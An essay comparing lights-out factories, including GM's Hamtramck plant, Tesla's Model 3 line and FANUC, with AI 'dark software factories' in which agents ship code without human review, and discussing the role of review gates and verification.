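# What lights-out factories can teach about autonomous AI software pipelines

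## What is a lights-out factory, and what is its software counterpart?

A lights-out factory is a factory, or part of one, that produces for hours or days with nobody on the floor. It is also commonly called a dark factory, because machines can work with the lights off. Manufacturers have tried to build such factories since at least the 1970s. Since 2025, some software teams have adopted the name and the goal, and run pipelines in which AI systems write, test and ship code that no person reads.

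### Four arrangements under one name

A lights-out facility can operate in the dark for a while "with minimal or no human supervision", according to the working definition in Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023). Few manufacturers have one. "Minimal or no" covers a wide range, and people use "lights-out" for at least four arrangements.

The simplest form of lights-out manufacturing is a machine that keeps running after its operator goes home. At Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic valves and actuators, operators set up the computer-controlled lathes during the day and check that the parts are good. The lathes then run unattended all night or all weekend, with an automatic feeder supplying metal bars. At Athena 3D, a printing firm in Arizona, printers used to sit idle after each print until someone came to change the print bed. A robot arm now changes it.

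A firm can also schedule a whole shift without people. In 2002, only machines worked from 3 p.m. to 10:30 p.m. at Evans Findings, a Rhode Island company that stamps small metal parts, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002). The company had 49 workers and made about 5% of its products unattended, though its owner hoped to reach 30 to 50%. John Hill, who owns a mould shop in Michigan, told Michigan Public (2011) that the operators go home and the machines carry on "in the building with nobody in it".

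Other plants always have people in them, but very few. Tilley, a consultant at McKinsey, gives the example of a Philips plant in the Netherlands that makes electric razors, where robots outnumber the nine production workers by more than 14 to 1. Tilley's figures also put FANUC, the Japanese robot maker usually named as the model of a dark factory, in this group, with four workers per shift at one plant. However, Machine Design repeats an estimate that the factory can run untended for up to 30 days.

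A plant with nobody in it is the rarest of the four. Air Products, an American maker of industrial gases, came close at the small plants it runs next to steel mills and other large customers. When a motor overheats or a valve sticks, the equipment signals an operator at home, who tries to restart the process remotely and drives over if that fails. If the danger is immediate, safety systems shut the plant down automatically. Assembling things without people is harder than making a gas that flows down a pipe. Managers at IBM thought in the 1980s that they could assemble printers with no people, but gave up the idea. "To get the last person out cost a ton of money," one of them, Steve Ward, told The Wall Street Journal, and IBM got more from designing products that were easier to assemble.

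In practice, these arrangements differ in how long a fault can run before a person sees it. Manbir Sodhi, an engineering professor at the University of Rhode Island, told the same newspaper about a small machine shop where unattended running had gone well until the shop took an order for parts in a costly alloy. One night a die broke, and the machine had no way to alert anyone. The staff, who were there every day, came in to find "things all over the floor", and that one night had cost the shop its profit for the quarter. Unattended nights usually go better. At ABA-PGT, a plastics company in Connecticut, workers arrive in the morning to collect boxes of gears that fourteen moulding machines made overnight and prepare them for delivery.

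Engineers and journalists had imagined all this well before machines could do it. Del Harder, an executive at Ford, brought the word "automation" into use in 1946 or 1947, by which he meant little more than extra machinery for making parts and moving them along. The best-known early picture of a factory without men is "Machines Without Men", a proposal by two Canadians, the physicist J. J. Brown and the inventor E. W. Leaver, which *Fortune* magazine printed in November 1946. According to David Noble's *Forces of Production*, they pictured a shop floor "barren of men" but kept a handful of skilled technicians in central control booths, where an alarm bell would ring whenever a machine was not working properly. Businessmen of the 1950s went further. In the automatic factory described in Time's *The Brain Builders*, a "big robot" corrects faulty work, inspects the finished product, packs it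 and ships it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of the feedback theory on which such plans drew, wanted a person to be able to step in and halt a process once it had started, which the businessmen had left out.

### How a change to software reaches its users

*Shifting Economies* (Cusumano, 1991) describes programming as a chain of translations. Developers turn a problem into a specification, and then turn the specification into source code that people can read. A program called a compiler turns the source code into the zeros and ones that run the machine. In 1991, only that last translation was routinely automatic.

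Suppose an online shop wants to let customers correct the delivery address after ordering. Someone first writes a specification, a statement of what the software must do: the customer may change the address until the parcel leaves the warehouse, and after that sees a message saying it is too late. A programmer then writes the code. Programmers handle such a change as a "diff", a list of the lines it adds and removes.

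Small programs called tests then run the new code on chosen cases and compare each result with the right answer. One test covers an order still on the shelf, another an order already on the van, and a third a blank address. If the tests pass, a second programmer reads the diff and either accepts it or sends it back. This step, called code review, is useful because a test catches only what somebody thought to test. A reviewer may notice that the new page never checks whose order it is, which would let any customer redirect anyone else's parcel, even though every test passes.

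After review, the team releases the change to the shop's servers and monitors error counts, response times and complaints. What it finds becomes the next piece of work. Cusumano stressed that teams go back and forth a great deal between all these steps, and cited estimates that maintenance after delivery can account for up to 70% of a program's lifetime cost.

AI is now used to translate specifications into source code. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results until it judges a task done. Given the address change, an agent would search the shop's code for the order page, edit it, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. The harness is the software around the agent that provides its tools and memory, sets its permissions and checks whether its work is finished. Because an agent can judge a task done when it is not, engineers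 can use these checks to set a stricter standard than the agent's own.

### From the software factory to the dark one

The phrase "software factory" is much older than agents, and it originally described a workplace for human programmers. Bob Bemer, an engineer at General Electric, proposed one in a 1968 paper, "The economics of program production". He wanted programmers to write, check and run their programs inside a single computer-controlled environment, with standard tools, measures of productivity and quality, and financial records that managers could use to estimate the next job. He hoped to reduce the huge variation between programmers; Cusumano cites studies in which the best were 26 times as productive as the worst. The System Development Corporation set up the first American facility to carry the name in 1975 and 1976, with about 200 programmers in Santa Monica. It was a factory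 in its discipline and its division of labour, with specifications passing through separate groups for design, development and testing.

Dan Shapiro, a technology entrepreneur, added the other meaning in January 2026. In *The Five Levels*, he wrote that he had seen dozens of companies struggle to use AI for coding, all moving through the same tiers. He modelled the tiers on the levels of driving automation that the US road-safety agency drew up in 2013. There are six tiers because the count starts at zero. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote a short note on Shapiro's essay, also titled *The Five Levels*, which sets them out roughly as follows.

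| Level | Shapiro's name for it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, with suggested completions or snippets pasted from a chatbot |
| 1 | The coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews all of them |
| 2 | The junior developer | Works in a pair with the model and still reviews every line |
| 3 | The developer | Reviews code full time, since AI generates most of it |
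| 4 | The engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, like a manager, while agents do the work |
| 5 | The dark software factory | Supplies the specification and receives software |

Shapiro calls the top level "a black box that turns specs into software". Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, described a team already working at that level under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

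Shapiro took the word "dark" from FANUC's factory, "a place where humans are neither needed nor welcome". This is the strictest of the four factory meanings, yet on Tilley's figures FANUC staffed at least one of its plants on every shift. The levels of the ladder measure how much of the work the AI does, not whether anyone looks at the result. A person reads the code at level 3, but it is hard to tell from Willison's summary whether anyone does at level 4. Phoenix, in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, argues that the level a team can work at depends more on its repository, the stored body of code, than on the developer or the model. If that is right, a better model does not by itself move a team up the ladder.

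### The box that goes missing

In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) describes a software factory as many agents working at once, each in its harness. Osmani makes a more useful distinction, based on whether a person reads the output before it ships, as happens in a lit factory. A dark software factory is a pipeline in which AI agents write, test and ship code that no person reads.

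Osmani's wiring of the factory, adapted from a talk by Dex Horthy, a co-founder of the company HumanLayer, is a closed loop:

queue → harness → automated checks → review gate → release → monitoring → back to the queue

Work in the queue comes from engineers and their managers, from incidents, and from user requests. The harness takes an item, such as the address change, and an agent inside the harness builds it. Automated checks then run the tests, examine the code for known kinds of mistakes without running it, and scan for security problems. At the review gate, a person approves or refuses the change. Approved changes go out to users, and monitoring turns what happens in use into new items for the queue.

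Nearly every box in that loop costs next to nothing to run and scales with the number of machines. The exception is the review gate, the only decision point in the diagram, which depends on human attention. When agents produce more changes, the changes pile up there. The dark version removes the review gate and leaves the other five boxes unchanged.

Removing the slowest step seems to increase output sharply. In the address change example, however, the tests pass because none of them covers the missing ownership check, and the change goes straight to production. Monitoring may also miss the fault, since the page loads and reports no error. The first person who could notice it is a customer whose parcel went to a stranger. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* also points out a legal gap, since existing frameworks assume that someone looked at the work.

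Osmani argues that an agent should get only as much autonomy as its owners can easily and reliably verify, so not every gate needs a person. A step can run lights-out if its check is quick, easy to run and hard to fake. People should still review work such as logins or billing, where a mistake would be serious and only a person would catch it. In the lit factory, people read the finished code and also settle the design before an agent starts, because a two-hundred-line plan is easier to judge than the two thousand lines of code that come from it.

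One of Horthy's examples of safe unattended work is a nightly job in which an agent fixes a single kind of flaw in the code and proposes one small change, short enough for the team to read in the morning. This is almost exactly how ABA-PGT works, making gears in the dark overnight and having a person at the conveyor in the morning. A manufacturer would call Horthy's job lights-out, but in Osmani's terms it is lit, because someone reads the change. The dark software factory goes a step beyond what most lights-out manufacturers have tried, because it removes the morning inspection as well as the night shift.

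It is hard to tell from a diagram whether removing the review gate is reckless or merely early. Manufacturers have spent half a century learning what happens when they take people off the line, including where it is profitable and where it ruins them. Based on their record, what should we expect from a software pipeline without a review gate?

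## Why did General Motors and Tesla fail to automate people out of car assembly?

Machines do most of the early work in a car factory. Presses stamp the panels, robots weld them into a body, and more robots paint it. People take over in final assembly, where they fit seats, wiring, trim and other parts to the painted body. General Motors in the 1980s and Tesla in 2017 and 2018 tried to automate much more than their competitors had, with as few people as possible on the line. Both companies later removed machines.

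### Roger Smith's factory of the future

General Motors (GM) lost $763 million in 1980, only the second losing year in its history. Roger Smith became chairman and chief executive the next year. Armstrong and Shah write in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* that after visiting a Toyota factory, Smith decided GM had to automate to compete.

Smith saw GM's problem as the cost of labour. In 1979 a small Japanese car cost $1,500 less to make than a similar American one, and many American executives blamed the gap on wages, according to a case study from the University of Texas at Austin. Smith told the car workers' union that every extra dollar it asked for made a thousand more robots look practical (Tuck School of Business, *GM and the Great Automation Solution*). GM had 302 robots in 1980 and aimed to have 14,000 by the end of the decade (Weber, 2008, *GM Centennial*).

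GM's one real attempt at a lights-out factory was small. The Vanguard plant in Saginaw, Michigan, made axles for front-wheel-drive cars. It had 12 assembly cells, a little over 50 robots, an automated storage system and a fleet of driverless carts that carried parts. GM planned for 42 hourly workers across two shifts and nobody on the third. The equipment cost $52 million, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*. Armstrong and Shah write of a plan for 4,000 robots at Saginaw, about 80 times as many as Vanguard had. Either GM cut the plan drastically or the plan covered much more than this one demonstration plant.

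In tests in 1987, Vanguard changed over from one axle design to another in under ten minutes. *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts* (Kochan, 1988) reported that in spring 1988 the machining area, which cut the metal, was fully in operation. But the assembly area had barely reached first trials, and GM had not yet built the automatic system for gathering the parts for each axle. A commenter on Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) said they had toured GM's "plant of the future" in Saginaw, apparently Vanguard, in about 1988. They remembered that the lights were on and that production crawled because of a problem nobody would explain.

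GM closed Vanguard in August 1992. It never ran the plant lights-out, though it did move some of the techniques to other factories.

### Hamtramck's first year

General Motors never planned to run Detroit-Hamtramck, the plant that made its automation programme notorious, without workers. The plant opened in 1985 to build Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles, at a cost of about $500 million. It had some 2,000 programmable devices, including 260 robots and 50 guided vehicles. *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported at the opening that it would also have 4,500 workers and produce 60 cars an hour. GM was automating particular jobs, but it was doing so across the whole plant at once. According to a passage reproduced on Lean Blog, Susumu Uchikawa, an adviser from Toyota, had warned the company that it was putting untested automation and a new workforce into a new plant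 at the same time.

In *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated*, Morris quotes Paul Ingrassia and Joseph White's 1994 book *Comeback*, which describes what happened next. As GM tried to speed up the line, a computer-guided dolly wandered off course. Painting robots sprayed each other, and GM had to truck the cars across town to a 57-year-old Cadillac plant for repainting. A huge computer-controlled welding machine, the "robogate", sometimes smashed a car body. Whenever that happened, or a welder went dead, the entire line stopped and the workers waited while managers called in the robot contractor's technicians.

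Other accounts also describe software faults. The analyst Maryann Keller saw the line stop for hours while technicians debugged programs, and saw computers send wrong instructions that put parts on the wrong cars. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005) retells these observations from her book *Rude Awakening*. In one case, robots put Buick Riviera bumpers on Cadillac Sevilles because they could not distinguish the two models.

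The famous story of the robots that painted each other may be exaggerated. An engineer who worked closely with the plant in the late 1980s commented on the Lean Blog post that some spray may well have landed on other robots, but that people now picture a gunfight. The argument holds either way, because GM lost the whole line's output when a welding machine went dead.

The Hamtramck plant had monitoring equipment, but the computers produced more data than the workers had time to read, so nobody adjusted the robots in time, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Results*. A year after opening, the plant was still running at half its capacity.

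By late 1986 GM was pulling back from automation. Two of its newest and most automated plants, in Detroit and its suburbs, employed substantially more people and were less productive than many of its American competitors' older factories, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*. Smith conceded that "the software has been a problem."

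GM also dropped its boldest plan for the next generation of family cars. Each car body would have ridden on its own guided vehicle between independent work stations, instead of along a fixed line. A faulty car could have waited at a station or gone to a repair bay without holding up the cars behind it. This would have been a good solution to the stoppages at Hamtramck, but it needed even more software and guided vehicles, and the engineers could not fix the bugs in time. They went back to "the most recent production method that worked", a conventional line.

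Hamtramck itself recovered. Larry Tibbitts, the plant manager, told IndustryWeek that simply removing the unproved and misapplied technology had improved production, though he gave most of the credit to employee involvement. Between 1986 and 1991, discrepancies per vehicle fell by 73% and productivity rose by 65%. Because 1986 was a terrible year for the plant, these figures somewhat overstate its improvement.

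Some of the improvement came from making the cars easier to build. When assemblers got an early look at the new Seville and Eldorado, GM made almost 300 changes to the designs. The number of fasteners in the Seville's bumper system fell from 217 in the 1990 model to 34 in the 1992 model.

The plant later brought robots back, and by 2001 it had more than 1,100, over four times the 260 it opened with, along with 3,377 hourly workers. The time to build a car had fallen from 43.1 hours in 1999 to 30.4, according to Automotive Design & Production. So 260 robots were not in themselves too many for a car plant, whatever went wrong in 1985.

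### How far behind was GM?

The usual evidence that automation did GM no good is the number of cars made per employee, which is a misleading measure of productivity. In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, Ford made 16.1, and Toyota made as many as 57.7, according to the Tuck School of Business, but Toyota was not five times as productive as GM.

But the companies did different amounts of the work themselves. GM's own factories made over two-thirds of the parts in its cars. In Japan, subcontractors made 70% or more of each car's components, measured by cost, according to Cusumano's *Manufacturing Innovation*. GM's employee count therefore included most of the people who made its parts, while Toyota's did not.

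As a rough correction, suppose that GM did two-thirds of the work on each of its cars and Toyota did 30%. Toyota's 57.7 cars then contain about as much in-house work as 26 GM cars, and the gap shrinks from five to one to a little over two to one. This treats a share of the parts as a share of the labour, so it is only a guide to the size of the error. But it agrees with Cusumano's more careful work, which adjusts for bought-in parts, working hours and capacity use. By those figures, Toyota had passed the American companies by 1965, and by about 1980 Japanese makers needed half as many workers per car.

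*Assessing the Resource Base of Japanese and U.S. Auto Producers* (Lieberman and Dhawan, 2005) avoids the problem by measuring value added per employee. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it pays for outside materials and services, so it excludes the suppliers' work. Tuck School of Business cites research by Lieberman and Dhawan which found that GM's plant productivity, already behind Toyota's, declined further between 1984 and 1991, when the new machinery from Smith's programme should have been raising it.

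Lieberman and Dhawan found that Toyota had the most capital per worker of all the companies they studied, so it didn't win by avoiding machines. But it became efficient before it became highly automated. According to Cusumano's history, when Toyota overtook the Americans in the 1960s, it had about as much equipment per employee as they did. By the early 1980s it had at least twice as much per employee, but still only about the same amount per car, because each worker turned out more cars.

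### What the money bought

The sums that Roger Smith is usually said to have spent on robots at GM ($40 billion, $45 billion or $90 billion) are not figures for robots. The $45 billion comes from GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, who said in 1986 that the company had spent that much "on the automotive business" since 1980. The University of Texas at Austin gives $42 billion for 1980 to 1987 as the cost of re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones. Weber's $40 billion also covers a capital spending programme of this kind, from a decade in which GM also spent $2 billion expanding in Europe.

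The $90 billion figure has the weakest support. Lean Blog gives it for a ten-year period and describes a search for a reference. The figure is not absurd, since GM planned to spend another $34.7 billion from 1986 to 1989, which with the first $45 billion makes about $80 billion for the decade. But that total would cover all of GM's spending on plants, tools and new models.

Tuck School of Business states that most of the money went into factory automation but gives no breakdown. It is hard to know how much of a new plant to count as automation, since a paint shop needs a building whether robots or people do the painting. The best-known failures, Hamtramck and the equipment at Vanguard, together cost about $550 million, a little over 1% of the $45 billion.

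Even so, the spending brought poor returns overall. By 1985, internal reports showed that four years of heavy investment had not reduced the Japanese cost advantage. GM's finance chief observed that capital spending seemed almost inversely related to operating profit, and that $34.7 billion would have bought both Toyota and Nissan at recent market prices. GM spent $6 billion in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985. Because the spending was spread over several years, the board could have stopped at any point, but it kept approving more.

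Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at GM, Chrysler and Ford, best explained why GM did not save money by removing workers. Factory accountants distinguish direct labour, the people who work on the product, from indirect labour, the people who look after the plant. GM's accounting credited managers with a saving for each direct job they cut. Lutz said GM was in fact "getting rid of direct labor but replacing it with indirect labor", and taking on huge capital costs. The technicians needed to run an automated plant cost much more than the hourly workers they replaced.

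Lutz added that a fully automated plant loses its flexibility and earns a return only if it always runs at full capacity. Machinery costs the same whether it makes sixty cars an hour or thirty. At Hamtramck, GM was paying for machines that sat half idle while it still employed thousands of people.

### Tesla's alien dreadnought

Thirty years later, Elon Musk tried to do what Smith had not managed. In 2016 Tesla had about 325,000 orders for the Model 3, its first mass-market car, and was promising to build 5,000 a week by 2018, according to the robotics newsletter 7 Degrees of Freedom. That is one car every two minutes, day and night. Musk called the planned factory the "alien dreadnought". Tesla would build it in three stages, reducing the number of people in assembly as it went. MIT Technology Review's *Tesla’s Next Broken Promise* quotes him as saying that if people stayed on the line,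 "you drop to people speed".

Model 3 production began slowly. Tesla made 260 of the cars in the third quarter of 2017 and 2,425 in the fourth, according to *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018). At the end of March 2018 it built 2,020 in a week, short of a target it had already lowered to 2,500. According to the engineering site Wevolver, the robots missed their speed and quality requirements, and small inefficiencies added up to long delays. Tesla hired hundreds of temporary workers to fill the gaps.

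Musk had explained the basic difficulty in November 2017, in remarks quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*. Tesla could make more of the older Model S and Model X by adding hours of labour, because they relied much less on automation. With the Model 3, he said, "either the machine works, or it doesn't, or it's limping along", and output fell badly short. When a machine is the bottleneck, extra workers can't raise output unless the factory has kept a way to do the job by hand.

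Tesla's best-known mistake was a conveyor network that carried parts to the line. Musk called it "crazy, complex", said it was not working, and had it removed.

Another machine was meant to pick up fibreglass mats and lay them on top of the battery pack. Musk called it the "flufferbot" on Tesla's earnings call in May 2018. Machines are bad at picking up fluff, which people can do easily, and the robot, with its elaborate vision system, kept holding up battery production. Eventually Musk asked what the mats were for. In a 2021 interview he recalled that the battery team thought they were there to reduce noise, while the noise team thought they were there for fire safety. Tesla's engineers compared the sound inside a car with and without the mats, found no difference, and dropped them as unnecessary.

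On 13 April 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been a mistake, "my mistake", and that "humans are underrated". In June Tesla put up a very large tent beside the factory and built another assembly line inside it in about three weeks. This line relied mainly on people. In the last week of June the company made 5,031 Model 3s, about six months late. Tesla was also repairing its automated lines during those months, so the tent was not the only reason it reached that number.

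### Why final assembly resists robots

A month before Musk's admission, Max Warburton and Toni Sacconaghi, two analysts at the research firm Sanford C. Bernstein, argued that the plan could not work. Most carmakers automate stamping, welding and painting. Tesla had also tried to automate final assembly, and spent about twice as much per unit of capacity as a traditional carmaker. "Automation in final assembly doesn't work," wrote Warburton, who had studied car plants around the world for an MIT research programme before going into finance.

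The analysts' explanation was that parts vary. A robot can tighten a bolt with the same force every time, but it does not detect a crooked thread, a bolt that doesn't quite fit, a misaligned fastener or a defective seal. "Humans are really good at this," the analysts wrote, as quoted in Quartz's *How Tesla "shot itself in the foot” by hyper-automating Model 3 production* (2018). A person who sees a bad part can stop, get another and tell somebody. A robot without the right sensor drives the bolt in anyway, and the fault shows up later on the assembly line or as a rattle in the customer's car.

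Variety between cars makes this worse, because different models and options need different parts, and final assembly depends on each part reaching the right place at the right moment. The Hamtramck plant, for example, put Riviera bumpers on Sevilles.

The analysts pointed to Volkswagen, Fiat and GM as companies that had tried and failed before. At Volkswagen's Hall 54 in Wolfsburg, machines did about a quarter of the Golf's final assembly from 1983, a high share for the time. Fiat followed a few years later with its plant at Cassino, which built the Tipo. Both plants produced cars in large numbers, so "failed" must mean that the extra automation wasn't worth what it cost. Warburton supports that reading when he writes that German carmakers, traditionally the keenest on automation, had been "rowing back on it in recent years".

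Bernstein also estimated what success would have been worth to Tesla, in a calculation that Business Insider's *The robots are killing Tesla* quotes. It puts numbers on Lutz's complaint:

| Step in the estimate | Per car |
|---|---|
| Labour saved by automating half of a 10-hour final assembly, at $30 an hour | $150 |
| One hour of a robotics engineer to program and maintain the machines | −$100 |
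| Net saving on labour | $50 |
| Extra machinery, $4,000 per car of yearly capacity, spread over 7 years | about −$570 |
| Result | a loss of about $520 |

On these figures, the extra machinery would have had to cost less than $350 per car of yearly capacity to break even. The estimate also assumes the plant runs at full capacity. At half capacity, as at Hamtramck, the machinery costs over $1,100 per car.

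Bernstein's numbers are rough. The analysts admitted that hardly any outsiders had seen the Model 3 line, and the $4,000 probably includes spending unrelated to final assembly. But even if only a quarter of that money went on final assembly, the machinery would still have cost nearly three times what it saved, because there was so little labour cost left to cut. Ten hours of labour at $30 an hour comes to $300, on a car that Tesla hoped to sell for $35,000.

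Warburton's claim that automation is "statistically inversely correlated to quality" is weaker evidence. Carmakers with unstable processes may buy more robots to try to fix those processes, which would produce the same correlation.

### Which mistakes did the damage?

Variable parts explain only some of what went wrong. Hamtramck's worst stoppages came from welding and painting, jobs that robots do well in other car factories. Tesla had trouble with welding, battery packs and final assembly. The two companies made several different mistakes, which need different remedies.

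Both companies changed too much at once. GM had a new plant, new machines, new software and a new workforce at Hamtramck, and Tesla had a new car and a new production process in a factory it was rebuilding. When a body came off the line crooked, the cause could be the part, the robot, the program or the person who had set it up, and none of these had yet proved reliable. Musk said that Tesla should have introduced the Model 3's new technology in stages.

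Ford and Chrysler were both close to bankruptcy in the early 1980s and could not afford to automate at GM's pace, so they automated more slowly and systematically and avoided GM's troubles, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Failure Reasons*. GM seems to have learned to go slower by 1986. Richard LeFauve, who ran its new Saturn division, said that "you can't start it out with a big-bang approach", and planned a start slow enough to solve each problem as it came up.

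These problems fade as people learn the machines, which is partly why Hamtramck later ran well with over 1,100 robots. Variable parts remain difficult for longer. The German carmakers cut back on automation in final assembly even as they gained experience, so novelty can't have been the only obstacle.

The flufferbot shows a different mistake, which was automating a step Tesla didn't need. If better engineering had made the robot work, Tesla would have kept paying for the machine and the mats and using time on the line to install them, and might never have asked what the mats were for. The conveyor network may have been a similar case, since Tesla got by without it. Warburton quoted a rule from Japanese manufacturing, "stabilize the process, and only then automate", and wrote that otherwise "you get automated errors". The mats suggest first checking whether the process is needed at all.

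Small failures became large ones because each machine depended on all the others. Ingrassia and White wrote that GM had "bet the entire Hamtramck production system" on new automation working instantly. GM could have added a few robots at a time, with spare equipment to cover breakdowns.

The arithmetic of such a line is harsh. Suppose that 100 machines stand in a row, that each works 99% of the time, and that the line stops whenever one of them does. If they break down independently, the line runs

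0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time.

Give every machine a spare that takes over at once, and a station stops only when both are down, which happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. The line then runs

0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% of the time.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a line can perform terribly even when nearly every machine on it is good, and why slack is worth paying for. A stock of half-finished cars between stations gives some of the same protection as a spare machine, because the stations downstream can keep working while somebody repairs the one that stopped. A worker who can do the step by hand also helps. But spares don't protect against a fault that two machines share. If both take their instructions from the same faulty program, the spare will fit the same wrong bumper as the machine it replaced.

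Lean Blog and the University of Texas at Austin both argue that GM's real failure was management. They point to NUMMI, GM's joint venture with Toyota in California, which did better with much less technology. This is compatible with the other explanations, because managers chose to install everything at once and without spares, and they kept going after their own reports showed that the spending was not working.

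### What the two companies automated afterwards

After 2018, Tesla directed more of its automation at the stages before final assembly, where the parts are more uniform. Its German subsidiary Grohmann had already designed an automated line for making battery modules, which Tesla was due to ship to its Nevada plant in March 2018. From 2020, Tesla also used very large casting machines to make the rear underbody of the Model Y in one or two pieces instead of about 70. This eliminated most of the joints, so the machines did not have to cope with crooked threads or misaligned panels. Cadillac's engineers had done something similar on a small scale when they reduced the number of fasteners in the Seville's bumpers.

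Harbour, Schmidt and Berking (2018) argued in *Harvard Business Review* that carmakers could no longer cut costs dramatically through automation alone, because they had already automated most of the tasks that allowed it. Carmakers have automated a little more since then, including at GM's Hamtramck plant, now called Factory Zero, which builds electric pickups and sport utility vehicles. GM has installed more than 50 collaborative robots there, which are arms designed to work close to people, according to Weber (2026) in *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City*. They come from FANUC, the company with the famous dark factory. Weber says they attach various components to vehicles on the assembly line, and ITIF's *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 General Motors Workers* specifies that they bolt on body panels.

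The robots arrived as GM was laying off more than 1,000 workers at the plant, and the union filed grievances. GM responded that the machines improve safety and ergonomics, the Miami Herald reported. ITIF, a think tank that favours automation, blames the layoffs on weak demand for electric vehicles. It is probably right about most of them, because GM had already cut the plant to a single shift in January 2026, and 50 arms that do one job could hardly take over the varied work of 1,000 people.

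Compared with 1985, this installation is modest. The arms do one repetitive job in a plant that already works, and people still do the rest of the assembly. GM is also testing an AI system in the body shop that checks the quality of welds. Inspectors used to check four parts per shift by hand, and the system now checks every weld on every body as the line runs. Workers on the shift receive the readings and decide what to do about a bad weld.

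## Which factories do run unattended, and what makes that possible?

While General Motors was planning its automated plants, its representatives toured a Japanese factory that already ran all night with nobody inside. It belonged to Yamazaki, which makes metal-cutting lathes and milling machines under the Mazak brand. Six people worked each of the first two shifts, according to *Japan builds factory with no workers*, a newspaper report from 1981. The second shift went home at midnight, and the machines kept running for eight hours. A conventional factory would have needed 250 workers on every shift.

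Kemelhor's *Manufacturing Automation in Japan* describes the company's Minokamo plant in February 1986. Driverless vehicles carried parts between about 60 machine tools. At each station a loader put a raw part, such as a large shaft, into the machine, took it out after cutting and set it on a conveyor to the next station. One operator sat in the control room during the first two shifts, and nobody worked the third shift or Sundays. But the plant employed about 300 people, 60 of them engineers. The twelve in the newspaper report were probably only the crew that ran the machines.

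The plant seems to have made money. Its manager told Kemelhor that it broke even at about $10 million of business a year and was doing about $15 million. One of these figures must be wrong, because the plant made 250 machine tools a month, and $15 million a year would be only $5,000 for each. If the manager meant $15 million a month, each would have sold for a more believable $60,000. Delivery time had fallen from about 90 days to 14.

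Mazak brought the same routine to Kentucky, where in 1985 the plant was empty from midnight to 8 a.m. "We turn out the lights and go home," a vice president said in the Los Angeles Times' *Employees Exit but Work Goes On*. When a machine had a problem, it tried to correct it, and if it couldn't, it shut down until morning. Mazak then lost part of a night's work from one machine, whereas a broken welding machine at General Motors' Hamtramck plant stopped the entire line.

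### What happens before everyone goes home

Most unattended factories are machine shops that people staff by day and leave running overnight. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a machine tool company in Leicester, England, where the operator set up the machines at 6 p.m., checked them at 9 and left them alone until 7 the next morning. The 9 p.m. check was a simple precaution, since a bad set-up is likely to cause visible problems in the first few hours.

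Companies also choose which work to leave for the night. The Japanese toolmaker Okuma has a plant that can run without people for up to 72 hours. Seisanzai Japan (2019) reported that the plant's operators make small batches by day and robots machine medium-sized batches at night. Each change of part needs a new set-up, so small batches suit the hours when someone is there to do it. Haas Automation in California ran its machine shop almost without people on the second shift, but assembled its machines on only one shift. At a Seiko clock plant that Kemelhor visited, lathes and moulding machines ran around the clock, and workers fitted the clock movements into their cases by hand.

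Fabco-Air, the Florida valve maker, shows that lights-out production can work for more than mass-produced goods. It makes many different custom parts in small numbers, and by 2023 it had run machines unattended for 18 years. In the early days, a machine that stopped at night telephoned an employee, who had to get up and drive in. According to Machine Design, a robot now collects each finished part and passes it to a camera system that measures it. The controller can use the measurements to correct for tool wear while nobody is there. If a tool breaks, the system can stop the machine, or keep it running and set the suspect parts aside.

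Operators still get alerts on their phones, but they can now judge whether a fault is worth driving in to fix. If a machine would have run out of metal in two hours anyway, they leave it until morning.

Assembly without people is rarer, but it exists for small, standard products. IBM gave up on assembling printers this way but managed it with keyboards. Freitas and Merkle write that at its factory in Texas, a few engineers and technicians looked after the machines and nobody touched the product. A keyboard is much easier to assemble than a printer because it is mostly the same small part repeated about a hundred times. Philips's razor plant has 128 robots and keeps nine production workers to look after quality.

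### FANUC's thirty days

FANUC opened its first attempt at an unmanned factory near Mount Fuji in January 1981, at a cost of $38 million. Robots there made other robots, and the plant ran without people for one or two shifts out of three. FANUC expected 100 staff to produce about $70 million of goods in the first year, and 200 staff to produce $300 million a year within five years. That would have been less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary machine factory with the same output.

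The 1981 plant was apparently uneconomic and eventually shut, and FANUC revived the idea in 1998, according to Toth-Fejel, whom Freitas and Merkle cite. This is thin evidence for such an important failure, but FANUC itself calls a later project, a sheet metal factory that opened in 2000, its "first attempt at full automation". Whatever happened to the 1981 plant, the company took decades to reach the factory that people now cite.

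In the revived plant of 1998, one two-armed robot assembled smaller robots. It used a three-dimensional vision sensor and six force sensors to correct random errors in position, which car-assembly robots could not do.

The popular claim that FANUC's factory can run for 30 days probably comes from its 720-hour unattended manufacturing system, since 720 hours is 30 days. *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) argues that reports on this system praised the intelligent robots but overlooked the material handling that made unmanned running possible. The paper draws on an interview with Tetsuro Mori of Seibu Electric, who designed the handling system and so had an interest in rating it highly. The argument is still a good one, because a machine that finishes a part every half hour uses 1,440 pieces of raw metal in 720 hours. Without people, equipment has to store that metal, deliver each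 piece to the machine in the right orientation, and remove and store the finished parts.

In its sheet metal factory, which makes cabinets, FANUC found that parts handling in the first building was inefficient and small stoppages were too common. For a second building, in 2011, it changed the layout and added storage racks and buffers, which are small stocks of parts between machines.

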